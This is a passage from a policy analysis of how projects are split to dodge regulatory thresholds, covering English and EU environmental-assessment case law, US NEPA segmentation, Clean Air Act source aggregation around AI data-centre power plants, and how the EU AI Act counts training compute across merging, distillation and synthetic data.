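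In an earlier case, Burridge v Breckland (2013), these factors outweighed distance. A developer wanted to build a biomass plant and a combined heat and power plant about a kilometre apart, joined by an underground gas pipe. The council's committee considered both on the same day. The Court of Appeal held that they were a single project because each depended on the other.

A developer can change some of these facts more easily than others. Separate companies can own the two halves of an estate and apply six months apart. These steps add little to S, the cost of splitting, and remove two of the four signs. It is much harder to make a power plant work without its gas supply. A test that relied on ownership and timing would mostly catch careless developers, whereas under a test of interdependence a developer would have to redesign the project to split it.

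The test's outcome is also hard to predict, because the test has no scores or weights. The planning authority makes the judgment, and a court will overturn it only if it is irrational or rests on a legal error. The authority does not have to look for links between projects. In the Canterbury case, the court found that the council had received no information that should have prompted it to ask whether the two sites were one project.

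### A relief road and a bridge to nowhere

Whether part of a development could stand alone can affect whether it counts as a separate project. In Larkfleet (2015), the council at Grantham had approved a relief road that would help a developer build a large housing estate. The land for both had the same owner. Larkfleet, another construction company, argued that the road and the houses were one project. The Court of Appeal accepted that the two were connected but agreed with the council that they were separate projects. Hawkins notes that the road was also meant to relieve traffic, and that its environmental assessment had taken the housing into account.

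The judgment, which *R(Wingfield) v Canterbury CC* quotes at length, gives a practical reason for treating some linked projects as separate. If an authority had to examine every related scheme in full before it could permit any of them, planning would slow down and landowners would bear a disproportionate burden. The court told authorities to watch for developers who split a single project to get permission for an easy first part, but it recognised that developers may legitimately bring forward different projects at different times.

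The bridge at Ashchurch, in Gloucestershire, was harder to defend as a separate project. In 2021 Tewkesbury Borough Council granted permission for a road bridge over the Bristol to Birmingham railway. The plans included no road connecting it at either end. Its only purpose was to open up land for a new garden town, and the government money for it came with a commitment to pursue at least 826 homes. The money also had to be spent by a deadline, so the council wanted to approve the bridge before the housing. The council's planning officer counted the benefits of the future homes in favour of the bridge but advised the committee to consider only the bridge's own harms.

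Ashchurch Rural Parish Council lost in the High Court but won on all three grounds in the Court of Appeal in February 2023, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal finds for parish council in "bridge to nowhere" dispute*. The law firm Brodies says the Court of Appeal rejected the view of the planning authority and the High Court that the bridge was a standalone project. The bridge would have been useless without the planned houses, unlike the Grantham road, which would have been useful to drivers even if its houses were never built.

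Most infrastructure is more like the road than the bridge. Brodies contrasts Ashchurch with a case at Llandaff, in Cardiff, where a court held that a waste-water pumping station was not part of a large housing development because it would also serve other developments. In another case, the assessment for the Sizewell C nuclear power station did not have to include its permanent supply of drinking water, although the station needs one. These decisions may well be right on their facts, but they suggest that a part with even a modest use of its own has a good chance of counting as separate.

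### One project or cumulative effects

When a court decides that two schemes are separate, it usually adds that the authority can still consider their cumulative effects, meaning the combined effects of one scheme and others. In Larkfleet this was a reasonable substitute for treating the schemes as one project, because the road was already being assessed. It is a much weaker substitute when each part is below the threshold.

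Suppose again that housing projects above 50 hectares need an assessment, and that an authority receives two applications for 30 hectares each. If they count as one project, it covers 60 hectares and the authority must assess it. If they count as two projects with cumulative effects, each still covers only 30. A rule on cumulative effects determines what an assessment must consider, but neither project is large enough to require one. Although the damage to the land is the same either way, the applications exceed the threshold only if the authority adds their hectares together.

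English law partly closes this gap, since an authority must consider cumulation with other development when it screens a project. But it screens only projects that fall within the listed categories. In the Swale case, the court said that whether a proposal falls within a category depends strictly on the development in the application, and that the wider scheme matters only when the authority asks whether the effects are significant. A first phase can therefore escape screening altogether. Hastings council approved the first phase of one development without an assessment for this reason, according to Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Candlish) v Hastings Borough Council*, even though the applicant had announced a second phase that would come with one. The High Court later gave a less strict summary of the law in Larkfleet in 2014, saying that authorities should consider whether neighbouring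 schemes should be assessed jointly, as if they were a single development.

The order of the applications matters too. If the builder finishes the first 30 hectares before applying for the rest, the authority can take the finished half into account when it screens the second, but by then it can refuse or change only the second half. If the builder has not yet published plans for the second half when the authority screens the first, the authority may have little to consider beyond the first. In a case about two offshore wind farms, a court let the government approve them without assessing a future substation extension because the plans for it were still too uncertain.

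Adding up projects' effects can also make no difference if they are compared with a large enough total. Brodies describes a case in which a claimant named Boswell challenged three English road schemes, arguing that the government should have compared their combined carbon emissions with the national carbon budget. The court accepted the government's choice to compare each road's emissions with the budget separately, partly because scientific guidance advised against combining them. Almost any single road's emissions look negligible beside a country's, and those of three roads together might too.

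### Segmentation in American law

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Act sets no general size threshold. An agency usually begins with a shorter assessment and can stop there if it finds no significant effect. Splitting a project, which American lawyers call segmentation, helps an agency or developer avoid the full statement because each part may appear insignificant on its own.

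In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations telling agencies to consider "connected actions" in a single impact statement. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without another, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. Courts also asked whether each part had independent utility, meaning it would be worth doing even without the others. This is close to the English test of whether a project can stand alone.

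Thomas v. Peterson (1985) was an American forerunner of the Ashchurch case. The US Forest Service had approved a logging road in Idaho without studying the timber sales that the road would make possible. A federal appeals court held that the road and the sales were connected, because the road was meant to give loggers access to timber they could not otherwise reach. In Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC (2014), another appeals court ruled against the federal energy regulator for reviewing one upgrade to a gas pipeline separately from three others. The company had proposed all four in quick succession, and together they improved a single stretch of pipeline.

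Two changes in 2025 weakened this body of law. The first was the Supreme Court's May decision in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not fully examining the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the regulator did not have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an environmental impact statement should cover.

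The oil wells and refineries were other companies' projects, so the ruling did not decide whether a developer may split one railway into several projects. It probably still makes segmentation harder to challenge, because agencies now have more freedom to treat a neighbouring project as separate and courts have more reason to defer to them.

The Council on Environmental Quality had already withdrawn its regulations that April, following an order by President Trump, which removed the government-wide definition of connected actions. Each agency now relies on its own procedures. The older rulings on segmentation remain, but many relied on the 1978 definition, so a challenger has to rely more on the Act itself. The EU's rule against splitting is more durable because it comes from the Court of Justice's reading of the directive, which no single government can repeal.

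### Who sues, how late, and with what result

Planning authorities rarely bring these cases, because the authority has usually approved the split. In Madrid the authority was also the developer. The challengers tend to be outsiders, and several had to wait years for a ruling:

| Dispute | Challenger | Decision or first formal complaint | Ruling | Position at the time of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
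| Irish forestry and peat | European Commission | October 1989 | September 1999 | Peat extraction continuing |
| Madrid ring road | Environmental group | January 2005 | July 2008 | Road close to completion |
| Austrian–Italian power line | Carinthia's environment ombudsman | October 2007 | December 2009 | Line still a proposal |
| Puglia exploration | Regional government | 2016 and 2017 | January 2022 | Permits not yet granted |
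| Ashchurch bridge | Parish council | April 2021 | February 2023 | Council would have to reapply |

Outsiders can catch split projects because they can see a road or a drained bog, and because the law lets them sue. In Spain, for example, environmental groups can go to court if they have existed for at least two years and are active in the area, according to Gudin's *Environmental Impact Assessment Preliminary Ruling CJUE*. Outsiders can't see an AI training run in the same way, so a rule that combined several runs into one could not depend on them to notice that a developer had divided the runs.

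Nobody appears to have counted how often challengers succeed. Brodies calls Ashchurch a rare example of a court agreeing that salami-slicing had occurred. Six English and Welsh disputes about specific projects are described above, not counting Swale and Hastings. The courts found a single project in two of them, Burridge and Ashchurch. That proportion is not an estimate of the success rate, because these are cases that lawyers chose to write about. It also leaves out any split that nobody noticed or could afford to challenge. The rulings give good reason to expect few victories, because a judge who thinks two schemes are one project must still accept the authority's contrary view if it is reasonable.

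Pouikli and Tsakalogianni (2022), in *Criteria for Identifying Splitting of Projects (Salami-Slicing) Tactic*, studied EU and Greek cases and tried to derive criteria that could serve as rebuttable presumptions. If an application met the criteria, the authority would presume that the developer had split a project, and the developer would have to show otherwise. This would make the test stricter by moving the burden of proof to the party that knows most about the plans. However, honest developers whose small neighbouring projects happen to look connected would also have to prove that they are separate.

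A court ruling can come too late to change much. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* called the Madrid ruling a precedent but of little use for the M-30 itself, because the road was almost complete. EU law requires authorities to remedy a missed assessment. They may suspend or withdraw the permission or, in some circumstances, carry out the assessment afterwards. A late assessment can lead to better drainage or noise barriers, but it is unlikely to change the route of a tunnel. Governments that do nothing can face penalties. In 2019 the Court of Justice ordered Ireland to pay €5 million, plus €15,000 a day, for failing to act on an earlier ruling about a wind farm at Derrybrien built without a proper assessment.

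In Ireland, a successful legal challenge and a change in the law did not end peat cutting without environmental assessment. Ireland lowered its thresholds for peat extraction and forestry in 2001 to comply with the 1999 judgment, according to a summary by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. But enforcement did not follow, according to the European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice*, and the Commission opened a new case in 2019. Since 2020 the state-owned company Bord na Móna has stopped cutting peat, and the Irish Environmental Protection Agency has acted against private commercial sites larger than 50 hectares. Significant cutting without permission or assessment continues, especially on sites below 50 hectares, where local enforcement is missing.

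In June 2026 the Commission therefore decided to take Ireland back to the Court, 27 years after the first judgment. Commercial operators without the required permits were exporting 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about €40 million, according to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat* (2026). These operators have no need to split their projects, because they can break the law with little risk of punishment. In the builder's sum, the new thresholds left p, the chance of detection and punishment, close to zero on the smaller sites, so the law is still enforced only on bogs above roughly 50 hectares, the figure that the Court rejected in 1999.

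## When several pollution sources count as one in air permits

American air-pollution law has a written test for whether several sources count as one, whereas English courts weigh factors that have no fixed scores to decide whether two schemes are one project. Regulators add up the emissions from all the equipment that meets three conditions and compare the total with a threshold in tons a year. Equipment that fails any condition is counted separately, so most disputes are about whether a condition is met.

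### The thresholds and the three-part test

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a permit for building or expanding a major source of air pollution. Where the air meets national standards, a new plant is generally a major source if it could emit 250 tons (about 227 tonnes) a year of any regulated pollutant. For some listed industries, such as oil refining, the threshold is 100 tons. Regulators assume that a plant runs at full capacity all year unless an enforceable limit prevents it.

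The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sets out the duties of a major source in its *Complaint* (2026) against the AI company xAI over its gas turbines. The owner must show by computer modelling that the plant will not push pollution above national limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment before the regulator decides. A separate programme, Title V, requires an operating permit for most plants that could emit 100 tons a year. A plant can therefore be major under one programme and not the other.

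The federal test for what counts as one source, which North Carolina DEQ's *Stationary Source Determinations* quotes, combines pollution-emitting activities if they:

1. belong to the same industrial group, meaning that the first two digits of their standard industry code match;
2. are on contiguous or adjacent properties; and
3. are under the control of the same person, or of persons under common control.

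The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted these conditions in 1980, after a federal appeals court told it not to stretch the word "source" beyond its ordinary meaning. The agency wanted a definition close to the common-sense idea of a plant.

Suppose a company owns two gas-fired power plants that could each emit 150 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. If the plants are side by side, they count as one 300-ton source and need the full permit. If they are 30 miles apart, or if an independent company owns one of them, each counts as a 150-ton source below the threshold, even though the total pollution is the same.

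### Whether "adjacent" means near or connected

Summit Petroleum ran a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, and it also ran the wells that supplied the plant. The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, spread across about 43 square miles, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. Summit did not own the land between them. Neither the plant nor the wells alone could emit enough to be a major source, but together they could, as Seyfarth's *Plants Must Actually be "Adjacent" to Constitute a Single Source* (2012) explains.

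In 2009 the EPA decided that the sites were one source under Title V. According to Mondaq, the agency had never set a maximum distance for adjacent sites, and it relied on how much the sites depended on each other and on the fact that they produced a single product. By this reasoning, two sites connected by a pipeline could be adjacent even if they were miles apart.

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that view by two votes to one in *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012). It held that "adjacent" refers to physical nearness, and that a functional connection between two sites cannot replace it. The court also relied on the EPA's 1980 decision not to make function part of the test. The agency had considered doing so but declined because officials would have had to make too many fine judgments about how one activity related to another.

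The EPA's approach would have made splitting harder, as the English factor of functional interdependence does. But Summit's wells were scattered because wells have to go where the gas is, not because the company wanted to avoid a permit, and a test based on function would have treated a whole gas field as one plant. Under the court's reading, a company can at least predict from a map whether its sites will count as one source.

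The EPA at first planned to follow the ruling only within the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and three other states (Bumpers and Williams, 2013, *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA*). Another appeals court struck down that plan in 2014 because EPA regulations required the agency to treat companies consistently across regions.

In 2016 the EPA set a numerical distance for deciding when equipment is adjacent, but only for onshore oil and gas extraction. Two pieces of equipment now count as adjacent if they are on the same site, or if their sites are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment such as storage tanks. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's rule, *Building, Structure, Facility, or Installation*, has a separate paragraph for onshore oil and gas.

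Summit's well eight miles away would clearly fall outside the quarter-mile limit. A well 500 feet away would be inside it, but would still count as separate if it were on its own site and shared no equipment with the plant. The rule favours companies because a site is added only if it meets both the distance and the shared-equipment conditions. A company that can choose where to drill may also put its next site 0.3 miles away, just beyond the limit, and S, the cost of splitting, is then little more than the cost of some extra pipe. The EPA has set no distance for other industries, though in 2019 it advised regulators to judge adjacency by physical proximity alone.

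### Who controls the plant

Common control is easy to establish when one company owns both plants, and putting each in its own subsidiary changes nothing if the parent still makes the decisions. Common control is harder to establish when two independent companies rely on each other. EPA officials used to consider many kinds of connection, including shared staff, contracts, and whether one plant could operate without the other.

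The EPA narrowed its definition of control in April 2018, in a letter to Pennsylvania's regulator about Meadowbrook Energy, which planned to process gas from a neighbouring landfill. The EPA defined control as the power to dictate decisions that affect whether air-pollution rules apply to a plant or whether the plant complies with them. The landfill and the gas plant would depend on each other commercially, but neither could make those decisions for the other, so the EPA considered them separate sources.

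This test differs from those in company and merger law, which usually depend on ownership or votes. It protects a contractor from responsibility for a neighbour's emissions, but it also lets a manufacturer keep its own total down by having an outside firm build and run the boilers next door. To do so, the manufacturer has to give up real authority over the boilers, which is a bigger sacrifice than registering a new company.

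### One expansion in several steps

The three conditions determine which equipment forms a source at a given time, but an owner can also split an expansion over time. A change to an existing major source requires the full review only if it increases emissions by a set amount, which is 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides. An owner planning a 60-ton expansion could therefore present it as two 30-ton changes.

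The EPA adds changes together if they are "substantially related", meaning they have a technical or economic connection. For example, one change may be unable to operate, or may lose much of its benefit, without the other. It isn't enough that both help the plant make the same product. If the first change has been operating for three years or more, regulators presume that a later one is unrelated, though evidence of a connection can rebut the presumption.

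Suppose a brickworks adds a kiln that emits 30 tons a year and then makes a second change that emits another 30:

| Second change | Increase compared with 40 tons | Full review? |
|---|---|---|
| A dryer that only the new kiln needs, one year later | 60 | Yes |
| An unrelated paint line, one year later | 30 and 30 | No |
| The same dryer, four years after the kiln started | 30 and 30 | No, unless the regulator shows a connection |

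The presumption works only in the owner's favour. Two changes a year apart are not presumed to be related, so the regulator still has to find the connection. Ireland's old forestry rule was stricter, because it counted an owner's adjacent planting whether or not the plantations were connected. But an owner who waits three years to add a dryer has to run the kiln without it in the meantime. If the owner needs the extra capacity now, the lost sales may be a much larger part of S than the cost of a second application.

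The EPA issued this test in January 2009, suspended it within weeks and confirmed it only in 2018. States that run their own permit programmes don't have to adopt it, so the same pair of changes may need a review in one state but not in another.

Companies sometimes want regulators to aggregate their pollution sources so that they can "net" emissions, subtracting reductions in one part of a source from increases in another (Vinson & Elkins, 2012). If the brickworks closed an old boiler that emitted 25 tons, its 60-ton expansion could become a net increase of 35 tons, below the trigger, provided no other recent increases counted against it. The closure would count only if the boiler belonged to the same source. A broad definition of a source therefore makes splitting harder but gives the owner more reductions to subtract.

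### An enforceable cap

An owner can stay below a threshold by accepting a legal limit on a plant's emissions, without splitting the plant. Regulators call a plant with such a limit a synthetic minor source.

A turbine that emits 80 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour would emit about 350 tons if it ran all 8,760 hours of the year, so without a limit it is a major source. If its permit allows only 6,000 hours, the maximum falls to 240 tons, which is below the threshold. In 1987 a federal court in Colorado held that a general promise to keep emissions below a set tonnage was not enough. Limits on operating hours or materials did count, because an inspector can check them.

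These limits can be very specific. One EPA permit allows a plant 198.75 tons of nitrogen oxides and 170.16 tons of carbon monoxide a year, and even restricts the dissolved solids in the cooling water. It also limits formaldehyde to 8.35 tons, because a separate threshold applies at 10 tons of any single hazardous pollutant.

Like the builder who gives up five hectares, the owner of a capped turbine actually reduces the pollution, whereas splitting a plant in two leaves its emissions unchanged. Running the turbine for longer than the cap allows would break the law. The cap also makes the regulator's work easier, because the regulator can read a meter instead of arguing about which sources belong together, but the cap works only if someone takes those readings.

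### Two power plants for one data centre

A cap applies to each source, so a developer whose project counts as two sources can have two caps. This was the problem in a dispute over Project Jupiter, a data-centre campus for OpenAI under construction in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. In late 2025 Acoma, a company affiliated with the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets, applied for permits for two gas-fired power plants with 41 turbines. Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* gives their expected emissions of nitrogen oxides as 248.9 and 249.97 tons a year. Each figure was below the 250-ton threshold, the second by 60 pounds, but together the plants would have emitted almost 499 tons.

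The state's Air Quality Bureau accepted that both plants would supply the same campus but treated them as separate sources because their parcels of land did not touch. BorderPlex said the data-centre buildings had to be close together, which left room for the power plants only at two locations about 1.25 miles apart. According to Microgrid Knowledge, Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, replied that a small strip of land should make no difference when one owner's turbines serve the same facilities.

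The two plants had the same applicant and were in the same industry, so only their location kept them from counting as one source. The bureau's reason, as the newspaper reported it, addresses only whether the parcels touch, and parcels that don't touch can still be adjacent. The quarter-mile rule doesn't apply, because it covers only oil and gas extraction. Emissions so close to 250 tons show that someone designed the plants around the threshold, but an owner lawfully capping emissions would do the same. The emissions don't show that anyone chose the 1.25-mile gap to avoid a review.

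No court ruled on the split, because the developers replaced their plan for two gas plants with one for fuel cells, as News From The States reported. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), a draft from July, treats the new power plant as one source with 2,275 exhaust stacks. Its potential emissions of each regulated pollutant are below 250 tons a year, so it avoids the full review but needs a Title V permit. It would emit at most about half as much nitrogen oxide as the two gas plants combined. It is unclear whether the objections to the split contributed to the change of plan.

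The draft also addresses whether the power plant and the data centre could count as one source. Separate companies own them, and the department named about a dozen associated companies when it checked for past violations. The question has no practical effect for now, because the applicant expects the data centre to emit nothing and to get its backup power from the same fuel cells. If the data centre later installed diesel generators, the department would have to apply the three conditions, and the combined emissions could cross the threshold.

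The permit was still pending in November. The state Supreme Court had lifted a stay on the proceedings in September and denied an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The state and the developers then asked to postpone the public hearing, while finished buildings on the campus still had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit*).

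### Turbines on trailers

In its case against xAI, the NAACP alleges that the company and a subsidiary installed 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without an air permit between August and December 2025 to power a data centre. A court has ruled on whether the permit rules cover the turbines. Together they could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. Each turbine would account for about 63 tons on average, so the plant is a major source only because the law adds their emissions together.

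xAI did not argue that they were 27 separate sources. It relied on Mississippi's environmental regulator, which had told the company in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they were on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. The plaintiffs answer that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig. They also cite a federal emissions standard under which a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it is mounted on a vehicle.

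On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss the case. She held that the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). Earlier that month, the court had also rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the lawsuit. The October 30 ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

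If the plaintiffs win, the penalty could reach $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation lasting a year. But the ruling came almost 15 months after the plaintiffs say the first turbines started running, and the site had gained more turbines by then. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported in June that xAI had begun with 18 turbines and, according to court filings, had 57.

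## What counts as one model when training compute is added up

An air regulator decides whether a power plant crosses a threshold by adding up the emissions of all its turbines. A compute threshold needs a similar rule because developers rarely produce a model in a single training run. They train it on a large body of text, train it further on examples of good answers, merge it with other versions, and use older models to write some of its training data. If a law counted only the largest of these steps, developers could stay under the threshold by moving work into the others. The EU has detailed guidance on which steps to add together. California and New York rely on a single sentence, and New York has repealed a clause that dealt with distillation.

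### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give providers two formulas. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical utilisation of between 20% and 60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they wait for data or for other calculations to finish.

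Suppose a developer runs 8,000 chips for 40 days, or 3,456,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and reaches 40% of it:

C = 8,000 × 3,456,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other is the familiar rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, with P parameters and D tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six comes from the way a model learns. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. If the developer's 40-day run trained 130 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, then

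C ≈ 6 × (1.3 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same run is therefore above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ by one formula and below it by the other. The two results differ by a factor of about 1.4, the average difference Erben and colleagues found when they compared 23 estimates. Such gaps arise partly because the hardware formula covers everything the chips do, while the parameter formula leaves out some smaller operations. The omission makes little difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where the parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation.

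Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. P includes only those parameters, so it is 50 billion for a model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token.

The Commission lets providers use either formula. It also tells them to count every operation equally, whatever number format the chips use, so they can't lower the count by switching to shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

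### The Commission's counting rules

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their general rule, providers should count all the computation that has contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities.

A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main training on a large amount of data that gives it general abilities. Any later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, counts as part of the same model, before or after release. This rule has no time limit, so a provider that retrains a five-year-old model still has to count the original run. American air regulators, by contrast, presume that a change to a plant is unrelated to an earlier change that has been operating for three years. Different rules apply when another company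 modifies the model.

A provider that builds a model from existing trained parameters, known as weights, must add the compute that produced them to the new model's total. This applies whether the provider merges two models by averaging their weights or starts a training run from existing weights instead of random numbers.

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the provider counts the computation used to generate it, including any samples the provider threw away. For example, if a model writes 100 answers and the provider trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, because the provider needed all of them to find the best.

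The European Commission also lists computation that providers may leave out:

| Excluded computation | Example |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | A published collection of AI-written maths solutions |
| Training the parent model in distillation | The large model whose outputs a smaller one learns from |
| Training auxiliary models | A reward model that scores answers during training |
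| Diagnostic work | Safety evaluations and simulated attacks |
| Research that helps only through lessons people learn | Small runs that test a new training technique |
| Recomputation to save memory | Repeating a calculation instead of storing its result |

Some of these exclusions have a practical reason. Public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, so a provider may not know it has used any. Excluding diagnostic work means extra safety testing never pushes a model over the threshold.

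The exclusion for research is harder to apply. A provider must count the compute used to generate the 90 rejected answers in a successful batch, but it need not count the compute used in a failed data-generation experiment if it discards the results. A provider near the threshold therefore has a reason to describe rejected data as failed experiments. The exclusion also refers to lessons learnt by humans, so it is unclear whether it covers experiments that AI agents design and interpret.

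Providers should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate reaches the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it falls short, they should monitor the total throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission if it crosses the threshold.

The Commission promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology required it, but no revised version had been found by early December 2026. In May, the Commission's web page still listed only the original text from July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two conflicting 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the test it describes for whether a model is general-purpose, 10²³ FLOP plus the ability to generate certain kinds of content, is the same as in the 2025 text. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent providers its first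 formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Four cases near 10²⁵

Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, then trains the same weights three more times with the same amount of compute each time. Each run is below the 10²⁵ threshold, but together they total 3.6 × 10²⁵, and the model crosses the threshold one-ninth of the way through the second run. Releasing the model after each run would not restart the count. If the provider planned all four runs from the start, it should notify the Commission before the first.

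To avoid the rule, the provider would have to start each run from fresh weights. It would then have four separate models, none of which had benefited from the other runs. Heim and Koessler had this loss of capability in mind when they argued that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent.

Merging two models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each gives a total of 1.6 × 10²⁵, provided they share no training. But merged models often have a common ancestor. If both began with the same run of 7 × 10²⁴ operations and each then received 10²⁴ of its own, only 9 × 10²⁴ operations took place, which is below the threshold. The guidelines don't say whether to count the shared run once or twice. Erben and colleagues recommended counting it once, which seems right because the Act measures computation used and the shared run happened only once.

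The provider could also keep the two models separate and send each question to whichever one answers it better. No weights would be combined, so the rule on merging would not apply and each model would stay at 8 × 10²⁴. Erben and colleagues would not add the models' compute together either, reasoning that such an arrangement typically makes better use of the models' existing abilities rather than creating new ones.

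In the third case, a provider trains a student, the smaller model in distillation, with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. An older model used another 4 × 10²⁴ to generate some of the student's training data. That is enough for about 2 trillion tokens if the older model has a trillion active parameters and uses two operations per parameter for each token. The operations used to generate the data count only if the provider keeps the data private, which raises the student's total from 8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above it.

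The rule on discarded samples can also affect whether the total in this case exceeds the threshold. If the provider used only a tenth of the private data and had to count only that tenth, the total would be 8.4 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Counting the discarded nine-tenths brings the total back to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

A provider could therefore bring the student below the threshold by publishing its training data. Uploading the files costs almost nothing, but rivals could then train on them. For a company with unusually good data, this could make S, the cost of splitting, larger than the cost of compliance. For a company that already publishes its data, S is zero. Publication lets outsiders inspect the data but doesn't make the student any less capable. The exclusion also sets no rules on how long the data must remain accessible or on what terms.

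The last case is an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴. The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6.65 × 10²⁴ to 1.235 × 10²⁵. A provider that reports nothing because its estimate is below 10²⁵ may have a model above that threshold. The same is possible for any estimate over about 7.7 × 10²⁴, since 1.3 times that figure is 10²⁵.

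Under the Act, the presumption of systemic risk depends on the computation actually used, so the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵. The provider's duties begin when the model crosses the threshold. If later records show a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵, the provider has to notify the Commission. It is less clear whether the Commission would fine a provider for an honest estimate that turned out to be 15% too low.

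A provider that deliberately chose the lower of two plausible figures would not be using its best judgement, but this would be hard to prove. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty in its estimate, which would at least give an investigator something to check. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by requiring notification whenever the estimate plus its margin of error exceeds 10²⁵, but some providers would then have to report models that are below the threshold.

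### Distillation within one company

Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and keeps it for internal use. The company then uses 10²⁴ operations to generate private training data with the parent, and 8 × 10²⁴ to train a student model on that data. It sells only the student. Under the counting rules, the student's total is 9 × 10²⁴, even though the whole process, including the parent's training, took 5.9 × 10²⁵. The Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, so the company may have no duties for the parent either. If it sold both models, it would already have to assess and reduce the parent's risks, so it would gain less from keeping the student below the threshold.

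The broad definition of a lifecycle might close this gap. The Commission says it reads the word "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the student is a later development of the parent, the two count as one model, which has already passed the 10²⁵ threshold.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) supports part of this reading. It treats a smaller or more efficient variant of a larger model as general-purpose if the larger model was. This concerns the 10²³ test for general-purpose models, but the same reasoning could apply at 10²⁵.

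The list of exclusions suggests the opposite. Providers may leave out the compute used to train a parent "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission therefore seems to have considered that parent and student might be the same model, and to have excluded the parent's training even then. This is hard to reconcile with the lifecycle rule, which counts all of a model's own training. A student that starts from random weights also has its own large pre-training run, and the guidelines say a new lifecycle begins with such a run.

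The most plausible reading depends on whether the student inherits the parent's weights. If a company makes the student by cutting parts out of the parent and training what remains, the rule on reused weights adds the parent's 5 × 10²⁵ to the student's total. If the student learns only from the parent's outputs, the parent's training probably doesn't count, even when one company trains both. The lifecycle rule therefore leaves the gap open where it matters most, at least until the Commission or the Court of Justice decides otherwise.

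The gap is narrower when the parent does a lot of computation during the student's training. In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the parent's probabilities for every possible next token. Producing these probabilities takes about two operations per parent parameter for each token, so a parent with a trillion active parameters would use 2 × 10²⁵ operations over 10 trillion tokens. This computation probably counts under the Commission's general rule, which would put the student above the threshold even before its own training is counted. In general, a parent three times the student's size that labels every token adds as much compute as the student's own training.

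Distillation escapes the compute count most easily when the parent model supplies a small amount of very good data. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on high-quality synthetic data raised a small model's score on a school mathematics benchmark from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% of the model's original training compute. However, this was a single benchmark, and the researchers add that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning that larger ones show across subjects.

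### What the outside experts proposed

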